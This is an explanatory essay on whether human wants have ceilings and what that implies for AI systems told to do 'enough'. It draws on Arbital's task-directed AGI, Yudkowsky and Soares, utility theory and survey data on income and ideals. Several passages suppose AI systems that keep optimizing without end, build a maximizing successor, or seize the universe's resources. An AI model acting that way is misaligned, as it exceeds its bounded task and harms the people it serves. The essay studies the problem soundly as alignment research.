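# Whether human wants have a limit, and what that means for AI systems asked to do enough

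## The argument that a better understanding of people removes the limit

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much of it concerns systems that make plans, run software, spend money and direct other systems with little supervision. Such a system can cause trouble even with a goal that nobody objects to, such as protecting a building from fire, if it never reaches a point where it stops. One long-standing proposal is to give powerful systems only tasks that end, and one way to set the end is to have the system do "enough" by the standards of the people it serves.

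The proposal assumes that people have a standard for what is enough. If they always want to be a little safer, healthier and richer, a system that understood them well would keep finding more to do. Whether they do is largely a question about people, and economists and psychologists have gathered evidence on it for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Systems with limited tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the idea of limited tasks in the mid-2010s on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed system as one that follows a series of human orders, such as "Paint this car pink", each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. The definition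 excludes goals that more effort can always advance, such as "Make as many paperclips as possible". The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a system that carries out limited orders a "genie" and one that pursues long-term aims in the world on its own a "sovereign".

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, used a deliberately silly test case: a system that paints all cars pink without filling all the space it could ever reach with pink cars. There are three reasons to want such a system. It can ask its user questions before and during the work. It needs only as much power as the task requires, whereas a sovereign, an AI that acts autonomously, would presumably improve itself as far as it could. And it may be easier to explain to a machine what counts as curing cancer without killing patients than to explain everything that people value. Yudkowsky also named a drawback,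 that people who give orders to an obedient machine face temptation for as long as they use it.

These advantages depend on a condition that Arbital gives: the finished state must not keep becoming more preferable as the system spends more effort on it. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a system that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing. But the system cannot be completely certain that the first car is pink, and if it maximizes its expected score (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability), it will rank a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. Another coat of paint or another inspection can always raise the chance slightly, so the system keeps working.

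A partial remedy is to let the system accept any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold, say 0.95. The system may then stop at a modest plan, but it doesn't have to, because a wildly excessive plan also reaches 0.95, and so may a plan to build a second machine that does maximize. Yudkowsky left that problem open. The remedy also raises the question of who chooses the threshold.

### Why the people served might set the limit

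Almost any number will do for a pink car, but the choice matters more when the order is for something people value by degrees. Suppose a town asks an AI system to make its drinking water safe enough. The system can always add another filter, test or mile of pipe, and each addition lowers the risk to residents a little further. Somebody has to decide when the water is safe enough, and the obvious choice is the people who drink it.

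It seems better to let an AI system find out what its principals want than to have a designer set the stopping point in advance, because the designer would have to set one for every good and every community, and would often guess wrong. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. Here, a principal is any person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. To serve its principals well, the system needs a *model of wants*, an internal account of what they want, which it uses to predict or serve them.

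Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments under the Arbital entry about whether a system needs to predict what people want or can ask them instead. Christiano thought that a system which consulted a human on every medium- or long-term decision would soon need an impossible amount of human time. He proposed one that asks only occasionally and otherwise predicts and follows the instruction the person would have given. He also doubted that a machine could obey an order like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious system with few side effects could make a burrito without knowing what people would think of the long-run effects of machine-made burritos on society. He thought a system could learn to avoid unnecessary effects, and to report large ones for checking, much more easily than it could learn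 everything people want.

Developers have since asked AI systems to do a good deal of predicting what people want. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI wrote that its models need to understand human intentions and values as well as the specific instructions they receive. Askell and colleagues want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want new content. Researchers often go further and treat preferences as what an AI system should conform to. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this the field's dominant practice and criticizes it.

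The work has also become less like painting a car, which is finished after the last coat. In September 2026, OpenAI described its "dots", in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, as always-on agents that take "ongoing responsibility" for goals their users give them. A standing request to look after somebody's health or savings has no such endpoint, so the limit has to depend more on the principal's own idea of enough.

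The idea is attractive because most people's requests seem modest. Residents who want clean water do not ask for the whole county to become a waterworks, and a system that shared their sense of proportion would not turn it into one.

### The four premises

The objection is that this modesty may belong to a crude picture of people and disappear from an accurate one. It has four premises:

1. The limit on the system's work is whatever its principals want.
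2. A better model of wants tracks those wants more accurately.
3. Accurately described, people's wants for goods such as safety, health and wealth have no ceiling, that is, no amount beyond which a person wants no more of the good, even free.
4. Nothing else that people want or accept stops the system earlier.

From these it follows that "enough" grows as the model improves.

The town's system might begin with a simple model of the residents. They complained about the water until it met the legal standard and then stopped, so the model places the ceiling on their wants at the legal standard. If premise 3 is true, that ceiling is a mistake, and the residents stopped complaining for some other reason. Perhaps they did not know that cleaner water was possible, or did not think it worth another evening at a council meeting. A richer model would account for this and place the ceiling higher, but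 any finite ceiling is too low if people's wants have no limit. Greater accuracy can therefore only raise the ceiling or remove it.

Without premise 3, the argument doesn't show that a better model of people would raise or remove the limit, because premise 2 is only that the model would be more accurate. If people do have ceilings, a more accurate model might just as easily put them lower than the simple one did, and a system that learned more about its principals would then do less.

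Premise 3 also needs to be stated more exactly than it usually is, because "no ceiling" could mean anything from a faint preference for slightly more to a willingness to spend everything on getting more. The argument includes premise 4 because people want many things at once. The money for another filter could have gone to the school, and some residents would rather have their street back than have another year of pipe-laying. The town might therefore be glad to see the work stop even if its want for safer water has no ceiling.

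In this argument, the danger comes from a system that understands human values correctly, whereas most arguments about dangerous AI begin with a system that misreads those values or does not share them. If the argument is sound, a designer who wants a modest system has a reason to keep its model of human wants crude, even though the system will then serve people less well. Arbital lists one such proposed design, the "behaviorist genie", which knows a great deal about the material world but models human minds only in very limited ways or not at all.

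### Oxygen, wealth and a better world

A short passage by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conveys much of the intuitive appeal of premise 3. It appears in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI. They write that a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but a person with enough air stops thinking about it and does not keep stockpiling oxygen canisters. Wealth, pleasant experiences and the admiration of others are different. Most people who saw an easy way to become vastly richer would probably take it, and Yudkowsky and Soares hope that anyone who saw an easy way to make the world much better would take that too, and then go on to the next.

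They then suppose that a person's overall satisfaction is the sum of two parts, *f* for oxygen and *g* for the state of the world. Past a certain amount of oxygen, *f* stops rising, but if *g* never stops rising, neither does the sum. A single want without a limit is therefore enough to make the whole set insatiable, however many other wants behave like oxygen.

The passage is weak evidence about people. It appeals to what readers expect of themselves, and it says only that the want for wealth is "probably somewhat less satiable" than the want for oxygen. The claim also applies only when the opportunity is easy, so it is consistent with someone accepting a free fortune but refusing to work one more Saturday for it.

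A capable AI system, however, would make opportunities easy. On a companion page, *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall talking to people who say they have no vast ambitions. They ask such people whether they might consider wiping out malaria if a friendly genie reliably granted what they actually want and listed every side effect in advance. They conclude that laziness does not make a person easily satisfied, and that the same effort accomplishes more as a person's abilities and resources grow. This is a better argument for premise 3 than the oxygen example. If people stop asking for more mainly because asking and working are tiresome, where they stop today is a poor guide to where they would want a tireless servant to stop.

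The addition can also fail if something else in the sum falls as *g* rises. If each further improvement to the world also takes away something the person cares about, such as a say in how their own town develops, the total can peak and then decline, even though the want for a better world has no limit of its own. So the sum alone cannot establish premise 4.

Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about an AI's own goals, and they use human wants as an analogy. They claim that an AI with many strange goals, most of them easy to satisfy, would still prefer to use all the remaining resources of the universe if one goal stayed unsatisfied. The same would be true if it could never be certain of having achieved one of its goals, or if it had one possession that it wanted to defend forever. Applying the passage to an AI that serves human wants extends their argument and assumes that someone has managed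 to build such an AI. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?* they accept that an AI which only ever extended its user's will is possible in theory, but they expect it to be very hard to build.

Their forecast of human extinction doesn't carry over either. They expect an AI that is indifferent to people to destroy them as a side effect of gathering resources for something else. A system that accurately tracked its principals' wants would account for their wish to stay alive and keep a planet to live on. The logic of the sum does carry over, so a system that served people faithfully might still never finish.

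Premise 3 can be tested against evidence about people, such as surveys of how much money they call enough and studies of what they will pay to make a small risk smaller. If that evidence showed that wants have firm limits at modest levels, the argument would fail at that premise. If it showed no such limits, the argument would still need premises 1 and 4, which two replies dispute. The first reply is that people also want to make certain decisions themselves, so the limit lies where they choose to put it, not where a system calculates that their wants run out. The second is that people expect effort, cost and side effects to fit the importance of a task, no matter how much they would accept for free.

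Developers already write as if premise 1 were too simple. Askell and colleagues warn Claude against making too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. Similarly, under OpenAI's revised specification (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), a model may help users reflect but should not treat its forecast of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

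## Four meanings of "unbounded wants"

Premise 3 is that people's wants for goods such as safety, health and wealth have no upper limit. "Unbounded wants" can also mean several other things, and evidence that wants are unbounded in one sense is often not evidence that they are unbounded in the others.

The mildest claim is *non-satiation*, which means that a person always prefers more of a good to less, even if only slightly, so there is no ceiling on how much they want. A stronger claim is that *utility* is unbounded. Utility is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome, including in choices between gambles, and it is unbounded if enough of the good can raise it above any finite value. A third meaning is that utility rises in a straight line with resources, so that the millionth unit adds as much as the first. The fourth is that a person has no stopping point even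 after counting costs, because another unit is always worth more than the money and trouble it takes.

The table uses four simple formulas to show how these claims differ. In it, x is an amount of some good, such as units of extra filtering for the town's water. The last column gives the amount at which a person would do best to stop if obtaining each unit lowers utility by 0.01.

| Utility of x units | x = 1 | x = 5 | x = 10 | Always rising? | Passes every finite value? | Best stopping point |
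|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 5) | 1 | 5 | 5 | no | no | 5 |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0.632 | 0.9933 | 0.99995 | yes | no | 4.6 |
| log(1 + x) | 0.693 | 1.792 | 2.398 | yes | yes | 99 |
| x | 1 | 5 | 10 | yes | yes | none |

Only min(x, 5), which equals x up to 5 and stays at 5 after that, reaches a maximum. With 1 − e^(−x), every unit adds something but the total never reaches 1, so this want is both insatiable and bounded. The natural logarithm log(1 + x) eventually passes every number, but each unit adds less than the one before. Only x itself grows at a constant rate throughout.

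The last column depends on the price as well as the want. If units are free, only min(x, 5) has a stopping point. If each unit costs more than the one before, even the straight line has one. For example, if x units cost x²/20 in total, x − x²/20 is highest at x = 10. The reply that effort should fit the importance of a task relies on stopping points of this kind.

### What gambles add

Ordinary choices cannot show whether someone's utility is bounded. Hammitt (2026) points out in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that choices between outcomes that are certain reveal only the order in which a person ranks them, so any formula that keeps the order fits the choices equally well. The last three formulas in the table all rank six units above five. An observer who saw a person always take the larger amount would learn that the person was not satiated,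 but not which of those three formulas was right.

Gambles can distinguish them. Suppose a person has one unit for certain and can swap it for a 10% chance of a bigger prize and a 90% chance of nothing. If their utility from x units is x, they accept any prize above 10 units. If it is log(1 + x), the prize has to exceed 1,023 units. If it is 1 − e^(−x), they refuse however big the prize is, because the gamble's expected utility is always below 0.1 and the unit they already have gives them 0.632. Bounded utility therefore limits the risks a person will take to get more, but a person with bounded utility can still always want more.

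Hammitt is sceptical that even gambles reveal how much better off people become as they get richer. A person may turn down a bet because extra money would do them little good or because they dislike risk as such, and their choices would look the same either way. The philosophers Matthew Adler and John Broome rule out the second explanation by assuming that people are neutral about risks to their own wellbeing. Without that assumption, a utility function fitted to gambles describes what people would choose but may not describe how well their lives go.

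### The economists' standard formula

Economists who need a utility function for consumption usually take the formula

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where c is consumption and γ (gamma) sets how quickly *marginal utility*, the gain from one more unit, falls. At γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and log c takes its place. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), so each doubling of consumption halves it when γ is 1 and quarters it when γ is 2.

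That difference decides whether utility is bounded above. At γ = 2 the formula becomes −1/c. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises utility from −1 to −0.5, a gain of 0.5. The next doubling adds 0.25 and the one after that 0.125, and no fortune, however large, lifts the total above 0. With log utility every doubling adds 0.693, the thousandth as much as the first, so the total has no limit. When γ is below 1, each doubling adds more than the last. Utility is thus bounded above only if γ is greater than 1. (The steep fall in marginal utility at such values also drives Robert Hall and Charles Jones's model of health spending, in which people who grow richer put more of their money into living longer.)

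The best-known direct estimate comes from happiness surveys. In *The Marginal Utility of Income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007) used six large surveys from more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 to estimate the γ that best fits the relationship between household income and reported happiness or life satisfaction. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). Four of the six surveys are individually compatible with γ = 1.

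Happiness scales have a top, which makes it harder to use them to look for a bound. Layard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated how long noises lasted. Those who had to use a scale of 1 to 7 rated the longer noises too close together, while those who could use any number gave ratings roughly in proportion to the true lengths. If people compress their happiness ratings in a similar way, the estimate of γ will be too high. Layard and colleagues found some sign of this, and correcting for it lowered their estimate only slightly, to 1.24. But the correction still assumes the same formula for the underlying utility.

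Other methods mostly put γ at 1 or higher, but their estimates vary widely. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, pooled 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion, which equals γ in the standard formula, from 92 studies that infer it from how people spread their consumption over time. After correcting for publication bias, the average was 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* asked people to make hypothetical choices and found median values from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on whether the questions were about risk, timing, altruism or inequality. Most of these figures are above 1, where utility is bounded, but the economics average is right at the dividing line.

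If γ is only just above 1, the limit on utility makes little practical difference. At γ = 2, doubling a person's consumption gives them half of all the utility they could gain from consuming more, and a tenfold rise gives them nine-tenths. At γ = 1.26, gaining half takes a 14-fold rise, and gaining nine-tenths takes a rise of about 7,000-fold. Across the confidence interval that Layard and colleagues give, the rise needed for nine-tenths ranges from about 500-fold to nearly 1.8 million-fold. Their surveys cannot settle what happens at such high levels of consumption, particularly since the researchers excluded the top and bottom 5% of respondents by income, among whom they saw no clear relationship between income and happiness.

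A more basic problem for premise 3 is that no value of γ gives a ceiling, because marginal utility, c^(−γ), shrinks but never reaches zero. Researchers who fit this formula to their data will always find that people want more, since the formula allows no other result. A formula such as c − c²/20 has a limit built in, because its marginal utility reaches zero at c = 10 and then turns negative. An AI system given the standard formula as its model of wants would treat its principals as insatiable from the start, and more data about them would change only its estimate of how fast their marginal utility declines.

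### The St. Petersburg gamble and Savage's axioms

Theorists have a reason to care about boundedness apart from surveys. In the St. Petersburg game, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2^n dollars if that happens on the nth flip. The chance of winning $2 is one-half, of winning $4 one-quarter, of winning $8 one-eighth, and so on. Each possible length of the game therefore adds one dollar to the expected winnings, which are infinite because the game can last any number of flips. Someone who maximized expected money would pay any finite price for a single game, even though three games in four pay $4 or less.

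The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces the puzzle to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér proposed two solutions. The first put a ceiling on the value of money. Beyond 10 or 20 million coins, he wrote, more money would bring a sensible man no more pleasure. He knew that people would dispute this, so he also supposed that the value of money rises with its square root. More money is then always better, but each extra coin adds less, and his version of the game, which starts at one coin, is worth only about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar proposal in 1738, using the logarithm instead.

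The square root and the logarithm solve the original game but not the general problem, because both are unbounded. In 1934 Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If utility is the square root of money, a prize of 4^n coins on the nth flip is worth 2^n units of utility, and the expected utility is infinite again. The same method works on any utility function without an upper bound. It fails on a bounded one because, past some point, no prize has enough utility to offset its low probability. For this reason, the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1970 that a rational agent's utility should be bounded.

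Doubting that anyone could really offer such a game does little to resolve the paradox. The encyclopedia gives an argument by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson that the paradox is contagious. If a person thinks there is any chance, however tiny, that an offer of the game is genuine, accepting it has infinite expected utility. An agent with unbounded utility could let the remotest chance of an enormous gain outweigh everything else it might do. Another way to avoid the paradox is to ignore very small probabilities, as the naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. But every particular order of a shuffled deck of cards is far less likely than that, and one of them always turns up.

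Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of rational choice rules out the game. Savage started from seven conditions on a person's preferences, including that they can compare any two options and rank them consistently. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) states the theorem that anyone who meets all seven conditions chooses as though maximizing expected utility and has a bounded utility function.

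The bound comes from how many options Savage asked people to rank. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces it to two assumptions. The first is that there is an endless list of events, exactly one of which will happen and each of which has some chance, such as heads first appearing on flip 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second is that every possible way of attaching outcomes to events counts as an option. If utility had no bound, one could give an event of probability 1/2 an outcome worth at least 2, an event of probability 1/4 an outcome worth at least 4, and so on, which is the St. Petersburg game again. If one of the prizes were then improved, the person should prefer the improved game, but both games have infinite expected utility, so expected utility cannot rank one above the other. Savage's conditions can therefore all hold only if such prizes do not exist.

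Savage did not intend this. He and Peter Fishburn discovered it afterwards, according to Wakker (1993) in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*. Wakker attributes the bound to the requirement that people rank every conceivable option, and proved that utility can be unbounded if that requirement is relaxed and the other conditions are kept. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, had already given different axioms that do not force a bound. A more recent forum discussion, *utility need not be bounded*, proposes another repair of Savage's system and notes that the rival Jeffrey–Bolker theory also permits unbounded utility, because in that theory nobody can construct gambles at will. One participant objects that some people give these strange games a small probability and have preferences about them, so leaving the games out ignores part of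 what those people want.

So a theorist can make utility bounded or unbounded by choosing the axioms, without any evidence about what people want. The standard formula also conflicts with Savage's axioms, which imply that utility is bounded both above and below. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper bound but falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. When γ is below 1, it rises without limit as consumption grows, and log utility is unbounded in both directions. Anyone who wants to use the formula with Savage's axioms has to restrict the range of consumption.

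### Why a bound, or even a ceiling, may not stop a system

A system can have bounded utility and still always prefer more, so Savage's result that rational people have bounded utility does not ensure that an AI system serving them will be modest. A system maximizing 1 − e^(−x) ranks eleven units above ten, and a million and one above a million. The sixth unit adds only 0.004, but the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, and multiplying every value by a billion would leave every choice the same. A gain is small only in comparison with something else the system could gain or lose. If the system can get extra units without giving anything up, it will pursue a gain of 0.004 just as it would a gain of 4.

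A true ceiling does better, provided the system can be certain of having reached it. Otherwise, the system is in the same position as the one with one pink car to paint. Suppose the residents want five working filters and have no use for a sixth, so their utility is min(x, 5), and each filter has a 10% chance of failing. With five filters installed, the expected utility is 4.50. With six it is 4.87, with seven 4.97, and with eight 4.99. It keeps rising by smaller amounts and never reaches 5. Uncertainty has turned a want with a ceiling into one that looks like 1 − e^(−x), always rising but bounded. As long as installing filters is free, the residents' want for installed filters is insatiable, even though they want only five working ones.

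A threshold would end this, though an excessive plan can meet it as well as a modest one. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a 2015 forum post, suggests having the AI find a plan with a 90% chance of success in as little time as possible, which discourages elaborate plans. But if the residents choose the percentage, they need to decide how sure is sure enough, and for safe drinking water many would presumably say that surer is better.

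### Preferring more and being content

All of these formulas treat a preference as a reason to act, though people often don't. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally whether everyone has enough money, but not, in itself, whether some have more than others. He therefore had to explain what having enough means. Sometimes "enough" marks a limit past which more would be unwelcome, as when a parent has had enough noise for one afternoon. With money, it usually means that a person has met some standard, whether or not more would be bad.

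Frankfurt holds that a person has enough money if they are content with what they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be content. Such a person may agree that more money would improve their life, and would enjoy it if somebody provided it, but they have no active interest in getting it. They still satisfy non-satiation, because on a questionnaire they would always prefer more to less.

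Frankfurt's description suggests that the possible gain doesn't interest this person, in which case taking away the effort of looking for it would not change what they ask for. An economist could instead say that the person finds looking tiresome, and that the gain is too small to justify the attention. If that is the whole explanation, a capable AI system would end the person's contentment by doing the looking, just as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a reliable genie to end laziness. Frankfurt gives no evidence about how many people are like this, and the essay is about money. It is easier to imagine being content with one's income than with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the tap water is poisonous.

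But the distinction does reveal an unstated assumption in the argument about AI, that residents who would prefer cleaner water also want somebody to get it for them. A utility function can't represent the difference between preferring something and wanting somebody to pursue it, so a designer who wanted the system to respect contentment would have to add that distinction separately, for instance by having the system offer improvements but pursue them only when asked.

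The argument needs non-satiation, which premise 3 asserts. It does not need utility to be unbounded or linear. But non-satiation is enough only if further effort is free or the gain keeps exceeding the cost as far as the system can reach. The best stopping point depends heavily on how quickly marginal utility falls. If the cost of a unit drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, the stopping point moves from 4.6 to 9.2 when utility is 1 − e^(−x), but from 99 to 9,999 when it is log(1 + x). A person with several wants can also shift spare resources from one that is nearly satisfied to one that is still open-ended, so a quick decline in marginal utility for one want need not end the work. The argument also needs people to want their preferences pursued on their behalf, which Frankfurt's contented person does not.

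## What people call enough, and how it rises with income

Psychologists have asked people how much of various good things they would choose if they could have any amount, and most people named an amount well below the maximum. Pollsters and economists have asked how much money a family needs to get by, and over most of the twentieth century the answer rose with incomes.

### Ideals short of the maximum

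Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, surveyed 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, then repeated the survey in 27 countries. The second survey's final sample was 5,650 people who had passed an attention check, though the abstract gives 6,239. Respondents chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. Most averages fell between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did so for happiness.

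People could give any number when asked for their ideal IQ and lifespan. The median ideal IQ was about 130, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Around the World, People Have Surprisingly Modest Notions of the Ideal Life*. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal aging and 120 with a magic pill that kept people young. People could also answer "forever", but only 29.3% of the first sample did so even with the pill.

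At face value, these answers contradict premise 3 for many people. Someone whose ideal level of happiness is 75 would turn down 90 even as a gift. The wording explains part of this, because 100 on the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", and many people would think a life without sadness stunted. On the health scale, 100 meant "completely healthy", and it is hard to see what anyone would miss by choosing it. Choosing 100 for health also doesn't make the want endless, because a person could in principle reach complete health.

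People who fill in rating scales also tend to avoid the ends, more so in some countries than in others. Hornsey and colleagues reply that the cultural differences they found also appeared in the answers on IQ and lifespan, which had no scale. This is good evidence for those differences, but a general reluctance to choose 100 could still have lowered every average. The answers about society suggest such a reluctance. Respondents rated their ideal country on nine scales, including one on which 100 meant no crime at all, and the combined average in the first survey was about 72. Perhaps people wanted only moderate amounts of ambition or technology, which were also on the list, but few can have wanted any crime.

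The IQ question also came with a scale of sorts, a diagram that labeled 100 as average, 130 as above average and 160 as exceptionally gifted, so respondents may have chosen 130 simply because it looked sensible. And since an IQ score measures how a person compares with everyone else, respondents could not all have an IQ of 130, and their answers partly reflect how far ahead of other people they wanted to be.

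The lifespan answers varied less between surveys when people had experience to draw on. Without the pill, the median in Peru was 85 years in the first survey and 88.5 in the second. With the pill, it rose from 150 to 500 in Peru and from 150 to 250 in the United States, and fell from about 200 to 120 in China. The surveys sampled different groups of a few hundred people at most, but such large swings suggest that few of them had a settled figure in mind. If an AI system treated 120 years as the limit, a healthy 119-year-old might still want to live past it.

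Ideals also depend on where people live. In the second survey, the average across the five scales ranged from 64 in South Korea to 84 in Mexico. Hornsey and colleagues had predicted lower ideals in places with a strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu, Jain or Taoist tradition, where people more often see good and bad experiences as bound up with each other, and ideals there were about six points lower. A model of wants fitted to one country would therefore set the ceilings too high or too low in another. Richer respondents aimed slightly higher in both surveys.

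### The price of an ideal life

Hornsey and colleagues also asked about ideal income but discarded the answers because some people seemed to have given a weekly or monthly figure. Paul Bain, one of the team, and another psychologist, Renata Bongiorno, later asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and say how much money it would take, in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (2022). Respondents chose from hypothetical lottery prizes that rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world.

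Bain and Bongiorno explained in BusinessMirror's *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life* (2022) that they chose a lottery because thoughts of long hours, risky investments or even crime might otherwise have lowered people's answers. This choice makes their study unusually relevant to AI. If people name modest sums mainly because getting rich is hard work, they should stop doing so when the money is free.

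In every country, only a minority chose the top prize, ranging from 8% to 39%. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in a few, including India and Russia, most chose $1 million or less. People who wanted the maximum tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. A country's level of economic development made no difference.

The list of prizes may have influenced the answers. It had eight entries, and $10 million was the fourth, so people who were unsure and picked something near the middle would have chosen $10 million or a prize close to it. Bain and Bongiorno could have tested this by starting the list at $1 million or ending it at $1 billion. The question was also about what an ideal life requires, not whether more money would be welcome, so Frankfurt's contented person could choose $10 million and still prefer $20 million.

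People's answers are also limited by what they can imagine. Most people have some idea of what they would do with $1 million, but very few can say what $10 billion would buy them that $1 billion would not. A capable AI system could tell them, and could also point out that $100 billion would pay for a great deal of malaria control, which people don't think of when asked about their own ideal life. But some respondents may have thought about bodyguards and begging letters and decided that they did not want to be the richest person in the world. Their limit would be real, though it would come from the side effects of wealth.

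Even a firm ceiling at these levels would leave an AI system with a very large goal. For a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78, $1 million comes to $25,000 a year, according to Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life*. That looks like a small request, but $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Giving $10 million to each of the roughly eight billion people alive would take $80 quadrillion, several hundred times what the world economy produces in a year, so a system told to supply it would need a long time.

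The minority who want everything also matter if an AI system serves a group. If the system served a town by adding up its residents' wants, one insatiable resident would make the total insatiable, as in the sum that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Whether the system should add up wants is a separate question, and a town that decides by majority vote would not add them up.

### A minimum that keeps moving

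"Enough" more often means a minimum than the ideal people would choose without constraints, and the evidence on minimums goes back further. Since 1946, Gallup has repeatedly asked Americans for the smallest weekly amount a family of four needs to get along in their community. Fisher (1995), in *Is There Such a Thing as an Absolute Poverty Line Over Time?*, collected studies of these answers and of the budgets that experts drew up for poor and working families from about 1900 onward. In these studies, both the answers and the budgets rose faster than inflation as the country grew richer.

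The usual measure of how much the amount people call enough rises with income is its *income elasticity*, the percentage by which it increases when average income increases by one percent. If the elasticity were 0, the amount would stay the same as incomes rose, and if it were 1, the amount would remain the same fraction of average income. The economist Robert Kilpatrick estimated 0.6 from ten Gallup polls and could statistically rule out both 0 and 1. Irving Leveson's estimates were slightly higher, Denton Vaughan's depended on whether income was measured before or after tax, and Lee Rainwater's was 1.0.

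Kilpatrick also analyzed about 60 expert budgets that the economist Oscar Ornati had sorted by standard of living into minimum subsistence, minimum adequacy and minimum comfort.

| What rose | Who estimated it | Years | Income elasticity | Rise when income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup answers | Kilpatrick | 1957–1971 | 0.6 | 52% |
| Gallup answers | Leveson | 1947–1973 | 0.65–0.67 | 57–59% |
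| Gallup answers | Vaughan | 1947–1989 | 0.65–0.80 | 57–74% |
| Gallup answers | Rainwater | 1950–1986 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Subsistence budgets | Kilpatrick | 1905–1960 | 0.75 | 68% |
| Adequacy budgets | Kilpatrick | 1905–1960 | 0.88 | 84% |
| Comfort budgets | Kilpatrick | 1905–1960 | 0.998 | almost 100% |

The last column follows from the elasticity. At 0.6, doubling income multiplies "enough" by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. Suppose a family with $1,000 a week says it needs $800. When its income reaches $2,000, it says it needs about $1,213, so the share it considers necessary has dropped from 80% to 61%. After ten doublings, income is 1,024 times what it was, but stated need is only 64 times what it was. At an elasticity of 1, the family would still say it needs 80% of its income however rich it became.

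The gap between 0.6 and 1.0 therefore matters a good deal. Fisher attributes some of it to differences in method. Rainwater took the mean of the original survey responses, and a few very high answers can pull up a mean, while the published figures were medians. He also measured average income differently. The expert budgets suggest that the standard being measured matters too, because the cost of avoiding hardship rose more slowly than incomes while the cost of comfort kept pace with them. An AI system's target would therefore rise faster if it were told to keep people comfortable than if it were told to keep them out of poverty.

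In 1908 the subsistence budget for a family of four allowed 21.7 pounds of meat, milk and other high-protein food a week, four rooms, no electricity and no transport. By 1960 it allowed 54.7 pounds, five rooms, power for lights, a refrigerator and an iron, and 520 bus or streetcar fares a year. Its cost had almost doubled in constant dollars, from $1,360 to $2,660. The 1908 budget for comfort was $2,320, so an expert in 1960 would have called a family living on it poor.

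Fisher points out that people who answer the Gallup question have no way of knowing what others said ten years earlier, and the question does not mention the current standard of living. Respondents seem to judge what a family needs by how families around them live.

### Where need and income meet

Stated need also varies between people at any one time. Those used to a higher income name a higher minimum, a pattern the Dutch economist Bernard van Praag called *preference drift*. According to Milanovic and Jovanovic in *Changes in the Perception of the Poverty Line During the Depression*, most researchers have put the drift between 0.4 and 0.7. This means that a person with 10% more income typically names a minimum about 4% to 7% higher. *An Evaluation of Subjective Poverty Definitions* (1991) reports 0.43 for the United States in 1982 and a larger figure for the Netherlands.

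Preference drift is a nuisance for anyone who wants to set a poverty line by asking people, since the rich will name one figure and the poor another. Van Praag and others dealt with it by looking for the income at which stated need and actual income are equal. If m is the stated minimum, y is income and b is the drift, the relationship is

log m = a + b log y,

where a reflects family size and other circumstances. Setting m equal to y gives log y = a / (1 − b). The reason for trusting this point is that only people who live on roughly the minimum know what it is like. Those with more tend to overestimate what they need, and those with less tend to underestimate it.

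Kapteyn, van de Geer and van de Stadt (1985), in *The Impact of Changes in Income and Family Composition on Subjective Measures*, describe the same point as the end of a process. If a person has more income than they say they need and loses the difference, they at first regard what is left as the bare minimum. After a while they get used to it and name a lower minimum, so more can be taken away. The process ends when their stated need equals their income.

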